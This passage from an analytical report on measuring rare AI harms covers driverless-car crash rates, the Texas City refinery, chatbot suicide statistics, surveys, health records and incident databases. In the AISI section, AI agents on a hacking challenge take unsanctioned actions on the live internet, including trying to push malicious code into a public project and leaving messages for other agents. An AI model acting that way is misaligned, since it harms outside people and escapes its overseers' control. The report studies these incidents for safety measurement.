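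Waymo has since driven much further. EVwire reports the company's claim that by March 2026 its cars had covered more than 220 million miles, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. The company puts the difference at 45 crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 48. The fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, so it could cover 275 million miles, once expected to take decades, in about 16 months. But the cars drove those miles on public roads, often with passengers, so the evidence arrived after the release, as RAND had expected.

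### Which crashes count?

The result depends heavily on which crashes researchers include. Companies had to report almost any contact involving a driverless car, including scratches that an ordinary driver wouldn't report to the police. More than half of all US crashes in 2019 went unreported, as did about a third of those with injuries. Kusano and colleagues therefore added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures. Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it.

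Their records include 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. They considered 25 serious enough to report and another 39 possibly serious enough, and counted all 64. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. If they had counted only the 25, the rate would have been 88% below the human rate. Including the doubtful cases was cautious, and other methods have given similar answers, but the result relies heavily on the judgement of three readers.

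Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human benchmark far too low a bar. Human crash rates include drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so a self-driving car could beat the average and still be worse than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues accept this point and say that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a car "safe", but they consider the average driver a legitimate comparison. They are right if the question is whether replacing typical drivers would reduce injuries. A regulator deciding how good a car ought to be might want a stricter standard.

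Some of the difference has little to do with how well the cars drive. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Nearly half of the crashes were also on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, and there are no mileage figures to correct for speed. The gap between Waymo and human drivers ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, and Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police may explain this.

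Using injuries to draw conclusions about deaths also assumes that the ratio of deaths to injuries is about the same for software as for human drivers. The ratios may differ, because people kill by speeding and driving drunk, which driverless cars don't do, while software could have a fault that almost never has any effect but is lethal when it does. In 2023, a car from Cruise, one of Waymo's competitors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Counting minor collisions would not have predicted this incident, which helped to end Cruise's driverless programme.

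### The Texas City refinery

The explosions at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 show how badly minor events can mislead people about major ones. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge showed the liquid falling while the tower was overfilling, and a high-level alarm failed to go off. Liquid eventually shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which probably caught fire when a nearby truck backfired. The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180.

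After a two-year investigation, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) concluded in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that BP's methods of measuring safety were inadequate, and that a very low rate of personal injuries had given the company a misleading picture. In July 2004, the refinery's managers told a visiting executive that this rate was the "best ever". On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might also be the best ever.

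Other figures were getting worse at the same time. Incidents in which a substance escaped from its equipment rose from 399 a year to 607 between 2002 and 2004. The vent stack had already had eight serious releases of flammable material, but BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents and left three out of its databases. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range that the gauge could measure. Staff knew the refinery was dangerous, and its business plan for 2005 warned that it would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". According to a BP vice-president, senior executives considered stepping in but decided not to because personal injuries had fallen.

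The injury rate was probably a reasonable measure of the risk of slips, falls and similar accidents. Explosions have different causes, so preventing these accidents does little to prevent an explosion. A company can enforce seat belt and handrail rules while its pipes corrode. An annual injury rate also barely changes when the risk of a rare disaster rises. If the yearly chance of an explosion doubles from 2% to 4%, about 96 years in 100 will still pass without one, and the injury figures for those years will look the same. BP's rate also counted a death the same as an injury.

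The escapes and the overfilled tower were much better warnings because they were early steps towards an explosion. They were near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. A near miss helps estimate a rare harm when it shares most of the harm's causes and people reliably record it. Texas City had plenty of near misses that shared an explosion's causes but recorded them poorly, partly because workers feared punishment for reporting them. If BP had encouraged reporting, the number of recorded incidents would have gone up even if the refinery had been getting safer.

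The CSB recommends using both lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators record things that have already gone wrong, including near misses and injuries. Leading indicators show whether people are doing what is needed to prevent accidents, such as inspecting equipment on time. One leading indicator at Texas City, the share of process-safety tasks that staff had completed, fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The manager responsible said the decline followed BP's decision to stop counting this measure towards bonuses.

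Putting the measure back into the bonus formula might have raised the number without making the refinery any safer. Staff at Texas City often ticked off safety steps they had not carried out. They marked the safety review of the trailers near the vent stack as complete although nobody had done a significant hazard analysis, and everyone who died was in or near those trailers. Someone therefore needs to check a sample of the tasks that a leading indicator counts as complete. After the disaster, CSB's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* called for a national standard for both kinds of indicator, and industry has since adopted such standards, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine.

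AI developers could make BP's mistake by treating a fall in common, minor failures as evidence that catastrophic ones have become less likely. For example, a model that swears less often may be just as likely to attack a computer network.

### AI agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026, AI agents caused near misses that were much closer to the harm people worry about. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some agents had gone beyond the task and taken actions on the live internet that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected it, and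 AISI found no resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing organisations disclosed such incidents on the same day in August, and that some attempts to compromise outside systems had succeeded.

AISI published the number of runs as well as the number of incidents, so readers can calculate a rate. Public incident counts usually lack this denominator. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. This interval uses Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula for small counts. Rates differed greatly between models.

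| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The overall figure of 8.2% therefore depends on how AISI divided the runs between models. If it had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, about 25 would probably have gone wrong. AISI also counted 19 separate actions, but dividing 19 by 122 would be misleading because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent.

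The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. If the 122 runs provided only as much information as 61 independent runs, the interval for the overall rate would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%.

### Why 8.2% is not a deployment rate

AISI was testing the limits of what the models could do, so it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Ordinary customers can't buy this setup. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

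To turn 8.2% into a rate for ordinary use, we would need to know at least how often customers' agents face similar situations and how often the filters fail. If 1 in 10,000 sessions is similar and the filters stop 90% of unsanctioned actions, the rate would be 0.082 × 0.0001 × 0.1, or about 8 in 10 million sessions. But if the share of similar sessions and the share of actions that get past the filters could each be ten times higher or lower, the rate could be anywhere from 8 in a billion to 8 in 100,000, a range far wider than the uncertainty in AISI's measurement.

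Even this calculation assumes that the agents would otherwise behave the same. AISI isn't sure how far the agents understood that they were affecting real people, and a model can behave better or worse when it knows it is being tested.

The figure is more relevant to work inside AI companies and testing bodies, where staff may also run powerful models without the usual filters. AISI concludes that harm can come from agents in internal research as well as from people misusing public products.

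Like the releases at Texas City, the incidents also provide information about causes. AISI found that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and that in several cases only an alert human had stood between the attempt and success. We can't infer from the lack of harm that people would nearly always stop such an agent. Even if the 10 runs had been independent, 10 attempts with no harm would be consistent with harm in as many as 26% of them. (The rule of three gives 30%, but it is less accurate for such small numbers.)

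Simulating near misses is a safer way to study them. In September 2026, AISI reported on simulations in which a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Testers can repeat a simulation hundreds of times without endangering anyone outside it. If the conditions stay the same, the results can show whether a new model is more likely to carry out such attacks than the last one, though they don't measure how often it would do so in deployment.

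### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Another alternative to waiting is getting more information from each test. A standard evaluation samples one reply per query, so a query that produces a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts usually looks the same as one that never does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead sample many replies to each query. They define a query's elicitation probability as the share of its replies that show a given behaviour, and find that for many queries it is small but not zero, often below 1%.

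Researchers then look at the queries with the highest probability of producing the harm, which often account for much of the risk once a model is in use. As people send more queries, the highest probability among them is likely to rise. If it rises in a regular pattern, researchers can measure that pattern in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of queries.

For example, suppose developers test 1,000 queries. The worst has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the second worst has half that, the third worst has a third of it, and so on, so the tenth worst has a probability of 0.01%. The tenth worst is at the edge of the top 1%, so its probability is roughly what to expect from the worst query among 100. The table extends the pattern.

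| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |

With these figures, a standard test of one reply per query would have less than a 1% chance of finding any failure. If it found none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 300 harmful replies in 100,000 queries, whereas the extrapolation predicts about one.

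This answer is much more precise, but it depends on the pattern continuing. If the worst probability grew only fivefold with each tenfold increase in queries, it would reach 2.5% at 100,000 queries instead of 10%. The developers have to estimate the growth from a handful of extreme queries, so their estimate could easily be off. They also need many replies to measure each probability. To see about ten failures from a query that produces a failure 0.1% of the time, they would need 10,000 replies to that query alone.

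Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts for several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, at up to about 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested. At that ratio, 1,000 test queries allow forecasts for up to about a million. A service with 1.2 billion conversations a week handles 1,200 times as many, so its developer would need a sample of about 1.2 million queries to stay within the range that Jones and colleagues checked.

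The test queries must also come from the same mix as the real ones. Suppose one real query in a million comes from a trained biologist who wants to make a weapon. A random sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including such a query, and the replies to everyone else's questions may reveal very little about how the model would respond to it. Attackers also reword a request until something works, so their queries are unlikely to follow the pattern of ordinary users' queries. Testers can write such queries themselves and measure how often they succeed, but they then need another way to find out how many such attackers there are.

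## How can harm be measured when it happens outside the developer's view?

Off-platform harm is harm that the developer's records do not cover. It includes most of the thefts, injuries and deaths that people worry about. To measure it, someone has to collect information from victims, or from the hospitals, police forces and registries that deal with them, and then work out whether an AI system played a part.

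### Where the records stop

A developer's records usually end with the conversation. The victim of a scam letter may never have used a chatbot and can't tell which model wrote the letter, if any did. Someone physically hurt by a chatbot user may not have had an account either. In Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, a forensic psychiatrist says that chatbot use intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she evaluated in one year on violent felony charges.

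Some developers also release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer may then have no records of how these models are used.

Even when records exist, people may not connect them to the harm. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she had confided in the chatbot for months, while her parents, best friend and therapist didn't know how bad things were. Her family learned of the conversations months after her death, when the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of them on her laptop. A developer in this position has the conversations but no record of the death, and death certificates have no field for chatbot use.

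### What OpenAI counted

The best-known figures on chatbots and suicide come from a developer's own records. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what percentage of users show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The table converts those percentages to numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had around that time.

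| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

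To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as each kind of conversation, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and used a detection system to flag matching conversations in real use. OpenAI says in a footnote that catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. It doesn't publish the rate of false alarms or missed cases, and both matter a lot for something this rare. Suppose 0.10% of users really are planning suicide, and the system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 640,000 people, miss 160,000, and wrongly flag about 560,000. The total flagged would be 1.2 million, the same as the published estimate.

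Some misses are likely. OpenAI has said that its content-blocking classifier sometimes underestimates how severe content is. In a later update, it added that signs of risk can be subtle or spread across many messages. The company warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

The figures also can't be turned into a yearly total. That total could range from 1.2 million people, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to 62 million, if they were different people each week.

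### Why the figures don't measure deaths

OpenAI's estimates measure distress that people express on the platform. Most of these people would have been distressed anyway, and the estimates don't show whether talking to ChatGPT made their distress better or worse.

Deaths among users would be just as hard to interpret on their own. The US suicide rate was 14.2 per 100,000 in 2022, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* At that rate, there would be about 114,000 suicides a year among 800 million users, or 2,200 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. This is only a rough guide, since many users live in countries with different rates. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1%, there would be about 1,100 more or fewer deaths a year, but the weekly count of 1.2 million distressed users could be the same in both cases.

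OpenAI also estimated that its update cut the rate of replies falling short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. But better replies don't always save lives. *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) examines the launch of 988, the US crisis line. States that had been short of capacity answered more calls, but suicide deaths did not detectably fall, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest short-run reductions. Chatbots differ from hotlines, but the result is relevant because referring people to hotlines is a large part of what developers train their models to do in a crisis.

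Some people have concluded from national death statistics that chatbots do little harm. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that if chatbots were a meaningful cause of teenage suicide, the suicide rate should have risen with their use, but it levelled off and fell modestly after 2018. This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect. However, the rate also changes for other reasons, and a smaller effect would be hard to distinguish from those changes. Between 2020 and 2022 it rose 5%, which in a country the size of the US means more than 2,000 extra deaths a year. If chatbots caused 200 deaths a year and prevented 100, the effect would not be visible in the national figures.

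### What a causal estimate would need

To attribute a harm to a model, we need to know what would have happened without it. In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, describes three possible links between chatbots and psychosis. Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of the illness, cause an illness that would not otherwise have occurred, or worsen one in somebody already prone to it. A chat log may look much the same in all three cases. Families now suing AI companies over suicides face a similar difficulty, because a log can't show what the person would have done without the model.

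Researchers can't observe the alternative for one person, but they can estimate it for a group if they have three things.

Measuring harm outside the developer's view requires, above all, a fair comparison group. Suppose severely distressed people die by suicide at a yearly rate of 100 per 100,000 and everyone else at a rate of 10, whether or not they use a chatbot. If half of the people who confide in a chatbot are severely distressed, compared with a tenth of other people, the two groups' rates are 55 and 19. The people who confide in a chatbot would die by suicide almost three times as often even though the chatbot had no effect.

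The study also needs health or death records that researchers can link to chatbot use, because people who die can't answer a follow-up survey. Linking the records requires the users' consent or some other legal basis.

All this has to be done on a large scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase over the US suicide rate, a study would have to follow about 6 million people for a year, half in each group, and would record around 940 deaths. A study of 300,000 people would be enough to detect a doubling of the rate. Studying people already at high risk would reduce the number of people needed, as would counting hospital visits for self-harm, which are more common than deaths.

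*Teen Suicide and the Outcomes of Surviving Peers* (Cuddy, Currie and colleagues, 2026) used linked government records from South Carolina to compare students who had lost a schoolmate to suicide with similar students who hadn't. The exposed students became nearly 50% more likely to be diagnosed with self-harm. Schoolmates' deaths from assaults and transport accidents produced no comparable rise, so grief alone is an unlikely explanation. A study of chatbots could use similar records and a similar check. If a faulty update increased self-harm, the rise should be larger among its users than among people who used a different chatbot in the same weeks.

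### What researchers have tried so far

By December 2026, nobody seemed to have published a causal estimate of the effect of chatbots on suicide. The closest attempt concerns depression. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) uses three waves of a US survey to imitate a randomised trial, comparing people who used generative AI at least several times a week with people who used it less. At follow-up, the frequent users' depression scores were 0.18 points lower on a scale from 0 to 27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 points lower to 0.59 points higher.

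This makes a large average effect unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about effects on a few vulnerable people, as Perlis and colleagues acknowledge. If frequent use made one person in 1,000 worse by ten points, the average would move by only 0.01 points. Only 16.3% of the original participants returned for the follow-up, and people who became seriously ill may have been less likely to return. The study also covered AI use of any kind, including for work.

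The result is still better evidence about causes than a simple association. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that daily users had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression. PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026) describes a similar link with depression and anxiety among people aged 18 to 24 who had asked a chatbot for mental health help. Depressed people have more reason to ask for help, so we would expect both associations even if chatbots were harmless or mildly helpful.

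Other researchers have linked people's conversations to their health, with permission. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), 766 people in the US, UK and Canada donated 187,093 conversations and completed a depression questionnaire. A language model labelled 6,639 of the conversations as being about mental health. The researchers call these labels exploratory, and they used a version of the questionnaire that omits the usual question about suicidal thoughts. At the US suicide rate, a group of 766 people would have about a one in ten chance of including anyone who died by suicide in a given year. The study shows that some people will share their logs for research, but studying deaths would take thousands of times as many people.

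*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses social media posts instead of private records. It compares people's posts from the year before they began using an AI companion with their posts from the year after, and also compares these people with several control groups. However, what people post is only a proxy for their mental health.

A planned study by UCSF and Stanford University would compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records, which is closer to the data needed for a causal estimate. Because all the participants will be patients, the study may be better at finding warning signs in the logs than at estimating how many people chatbots make ill.

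### Asking people what happened to them

Social media companies faced the same problem earlier, and Meta measured harm in two ways. In 2021, it added bullying and harassment to its public reports on prevalence, the share of views in which someone sees content that breaks the rules (Davis and Bhattacharyya, *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment*, 2021). That year, Meta's Instagram also asked users directly about their bad experiences. As described in an internal Instagram document (2024), later a court exhibit, an existing survey focused on policy violations, but bad experiences also had other causes. Almost 240,000 users took part in the new survey, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* (2024).

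Fortune (2023) reports that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous seven days. News coverage also gives a higher figure of 24.4%. NDTV explains that this figure covers only young teenagers who had reported a bad experience that week, and that 51% of all users had reported one. The two figures are consistent, since 24.4% of 51% is 12.4%, which is close to 13%.

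A prevalence figure can sound far less worrying than a survey of the same users, partly because it is a share of views rather than of users. Suppose 5 views in 10,000 show bullying, a prevalence of 0.05%. A teenager who looks at 2,000 posts a week would have a 63% chance of seeing bullying at least once each week.

The two methods also count different things. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later advised Instagram, told the US Senate that well over 90% of the issues users reported did not technically break company policy. He added that in half of the experiences teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders (Bejar, 2023). For example, a photograph of a party can hurt a classmate who wasn't invited. A better filter for rule-breaking content would miss most of these experiences. Similarly, an AI model's refusal rate can improve while its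 replies still cause harm without breaking any rule.

People answering surveys misremember dates, understand questions differently and may choose to answer because something bad happened to them. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026). But many of these errors stay about the same from one survey to the next, so a company that repeats the same questions can still see whether harm is falling. Béjar's answer to such criticism, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, is that teenagers know whether they received an unwanted sexual advance in the last week, whatever the message said.

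Surveys work for events people can recognise, but less well when people have to judge causes or the quality of advice. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports on a national survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 19.2% had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Of those, 91.7% found it helpful, though some may simply have liked being agreed with. A survey on AI harm would do better to ask about recent events, such as losing money or stopping a medicine after a chatbot's advice. It should also include people who don't use chatbots, since they can be harmed by someone who does.

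How researchers find respondents matters as much as what they ask. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Raters found signs of delusional beliefs in 102 accounts, and found that a chatbot had validated those beliefs in 50 of them. Four accounts from friends or relatives described a suicide. These accounts help researchers learn how harm can develop, but they can't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many users had no harm to report.

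### What health records can add

Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, argues that health providers are probably the best source of representative data on harm from chatbots. His example is a Danish study in which researchers searched the records of about 54,000 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 38 patients whose psychiatric notes described potentially harmful use.

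Only 126 of those patients, or 0.2%, had a note mentioning a chatbot. Many more must have used one, so the 38 cases are probably a large undercount. *New research*, Aarhus University's summary of the study, calls them only the tip of the iceberg. It also reports that such notes became more common over time, but this could partly reflect wider use of chatbots and more doctors asking about them. According to the notes, 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health.

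Searching for keywords can also produce false alarms. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* identified 73 Vanderbilt University Medical Center patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Only 28 of them had what the raters considered AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot. Most of the AI psychosis cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. But more than half of the study period also came after that date, and chatbot use was growing, so the timing is weak evidence that the model contributed.

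Health records would be much more useful if clinicians asked every patient the same questions. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* suggests some, including whether a patient has turned to AI in a crisis and what happened next. Asking them takes a few minutes per patient. The answers would give researchers a denominator for calculating rates of harm, although people who never see a doctor would still be missing from the data.

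### Fraud statistics and threat reports

For fraud, the obvious sources are police figures and surveys of victims. Both measure important losses, and governments already pay for them. Police figures leave out victims who are too embarrassed to report a theft or don't expect the police to help. Surveys can reach these victims, but they reach enough of them only if the fraud is common.

Neither source is good for identifying AI's role in a fraud. The hypothetical chatbot from earlier contributed to 100 frauds a year. In a country that records 500,000 frauds, that is 0.02% of the total, too few to notice. If the country had 50 million people and its annual survey questioned 30,000 of them, the survey would include an average of 0.06 of the chatbot's victims. Any victim it did find would not know how the fraudster wrote the letter.

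Investigators can sometimes find out whether a fraudster used AI, because they may seize the fraudster's computer. Police forces could examine a random sample of solved cases and record whether the offender used AI, which model, and for what. This would also cover open-weight models, and it would give an estimate of the share of solved frauds that involved AI. However, fraudsters who get caught may be less skilled than the others, and a fraud that involved AI might have succeeded without it.

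OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers publish threat reports, which describe accounts they have closed for fraud, hacking or propaganda. These reports can describe how offenders combined AI with other tools in more detail than police statistics do. They also cost relatively little to produce, since the company has to investigate serious misuse anyway.

The number of closed accounts is a poor measure of harm. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters use a chatbot in one year and the developer catches 10% of them. The next year, only 500 use it, but better monitoring catches 30%. The number of closed accounts rises from 100 to 150 even though the number of fraudsters has halved. The developer also chooses which cases to publish, and often can't tell whether an attempt succeeded.

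The table compares the main sources on the three tests of significance, quantifiability and affordability.

| Source | Significance | Quantifiability | Affordability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's records of distress | Moderate; an early sign, not an outcome | Moderate; depends on the detection system | Good for the developer |
| Surveys of users and the public | High for harms people can recognise | Good if the questions stay the same; poor for causes | Moderate; costly for rare harms |
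| Fraud and police statistics | High | Good for reported losses; poor for the role of AI | Good, since they already exist |
| Health records | High | Poor until clinicians ask everyone | Moderate; intrusive |
| Threat reports | Moderate; good on methods, weak on losses | Poor; no denominator | Good |
| Linked chatbot and health records | Very high | Good, with a fair comparison group | Poor; slow, expensive and intrusive |

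Threat reports and reports from psychiatric clinics are good enough for noticing a new kind of harm. If several of them described the same problem, a developer would have reason to act before knowing how common it is. But a claim that a safeguard has reduced deaths, or that a chatbot has caused a certain number of them, would need linked records.

### The privacy objection

Linking chatbot conversations to health records would combine two of the most private records a person has. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Measuring harm this way could add to it, because some people would stop talking to the chatbot if they thought a researcher, an insurer or a court might one day read their conversations alongside their medical history, and some of them might have nobody else to talk to. Removing names offers limited protection, because a long conversation may mention a job, a town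 and an illness that together identify one person.

Researchers may rarely need to read users' conversations to measure harm. To test whether a safeguard reduces deaths, for example, an independent body could match the developer's record of who received the safeguard, and when, with a death registry. It could then delete the identities and publish only totals. Researchers who want to know what the model said would need access to conversations, which would pose a greater risk to privacy.

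Researchers can also ask users for permission to match their accounts to death records. Many accounts have only an email address attached, so users who agreed would also need to provide their name and date of birth. Researchers would have to ask in advance, because they can't ask users who have died by suicide. If 10% of a chatbot's 60 million users in one country agreed, the study would have the 6 million people needed to detect a 20% difference in suicide rates, assuming a baseline equal to the US rate.

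People who agree to take part may well be healthier or more trusting than those who refuse, so their death rate wouldn't represent all users. The developer could still make a fair comparison among volunteers by introducing a safeguard in stages and choosing at random which volunteers get it first, because the two groups should otherwise be alike. The result might not apply to people who refused, but it would be much stronger evidence than any available now.

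Health researchers sometimes work without individual consent. The Danish team, for example, had legal approval to search patients' notes this way, and it withheld exact counts for any diagnosis with fewer than five cases. Skipping consent is easier to justify for notes that a health service already holds and uses for care than for conversations that people thought were private.

Who holds the data matters too. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a space in ChatGPT where users can share their medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). The company could then have both the conversations and the health records of users who do this. But people who share a test result to get advice have not agreed to a study of whether the chatbot harms them, and the company has a financial interest in the answer. An independent body should therefore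 ask for separate consent and do the analysis.

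## What can counts of reported incidents show?

Few researchers have access to linked records of this kind, so public claims about harm from AI often rely on counts of reported incidents. The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which volunteers and editors maintain, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

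AIM has about six times as many incidents as AIID, mainly because the two collect and count cases differently. In mid-2026, AIID held 1,460 incidents, while AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker *How is AI harming us?*, which sorts AIID's incidents by type, gives an undated total of 1,600.

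### How the two databases collect cases

AIID depends on people sending in sources, mostly news articles. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some also search for cases.

Human editors then decide whether each source describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They normally exclude service outages and errors that occur only in testing, and they file general warnings and theoretical weaknesses separately as "issues". They don't investigate whether the allegations are true.

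AIM is largely automatic. It uses a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident must involve actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

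The same event can therefore count differently in each database. Suppose a scammer clones a man's voice and persuades his mother to send money, but a bank clerk stops the transfer. AIID would count this as an incident because it includes near harm, but under the OECD's definitions it would be a hazard. If the voice-cloning software had refused the scammer's request, AIID would normally record nothing, because its definition of near harm excludes cases where a system's own safeguard worked. Incident counts thus give little information about how often safeguards succeed.

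### One event, several records

News about an incident can continue for years, for instance when a victim's family sues. AIID's editors add later articles to the original record. AIM collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that AIM is likely to treat later ones as a separate event.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. In AIM, the number of matching entries rose almost tenfold, from 8 for 2024 to 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories about the problem, they were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

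AIID had fewer duplicates, but its entries covered different kinds of things. It had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six described individual people, three were about safety tests, and three covered many cases at once, including OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. When a language model estimated the number of harms in each entry, the total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025, almost all from two entries.

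A single record can also cover a very large harm. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in December 2025. AIID instructs editors in its guide not to create a separate record for every image in a campaign, so an episode like this could add one incident to the total, the same as a single scam call.

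### Which harms reach the press

Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell someone who will report it. The people running the database then have to pick up the report and decide that it meets the definition of an incident. If half of all cases were lost at each step, only 1 in 64 would reach the database. If everyone who knew of a recorded harm then began to report it, the count would double though no more people were being harmed.

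Some harms are much more likely than others to be lost at these steps. The press is likely to report a chatbot's shocking reply to an American user, but probably not a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, even though the model may affect many more people. Booth reports that more than a third of AIID's incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, often because articles about a scam name the platform that carried it but not the tool used to make it.

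Driverless cars offer a rare chance to compare press reports with a fuller record, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these collision reports with AIID's driverless-car incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. Allowing for late press reports raised it to 0.20 at most, which was still not statistically significant.

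They also used each source separately to classify every month by how serious the problem was and whether it was growing. The two classifications agreed in about 13 of 85 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance. (The paper gives 85 months, but the period it names contains only 74.) AIID had no incidents in 46 of those months, while California had collisions in every one.

This comparison is a little unfair to AIID, because California's figures include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, and AIID's include incidents in other states and incidents involving cars with a human supervising. Press reports might still capture most serious crashes. But a researcher with only AIID's monthly counts would have learned very little about when collisions were rising or falling.

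### The denominator problem

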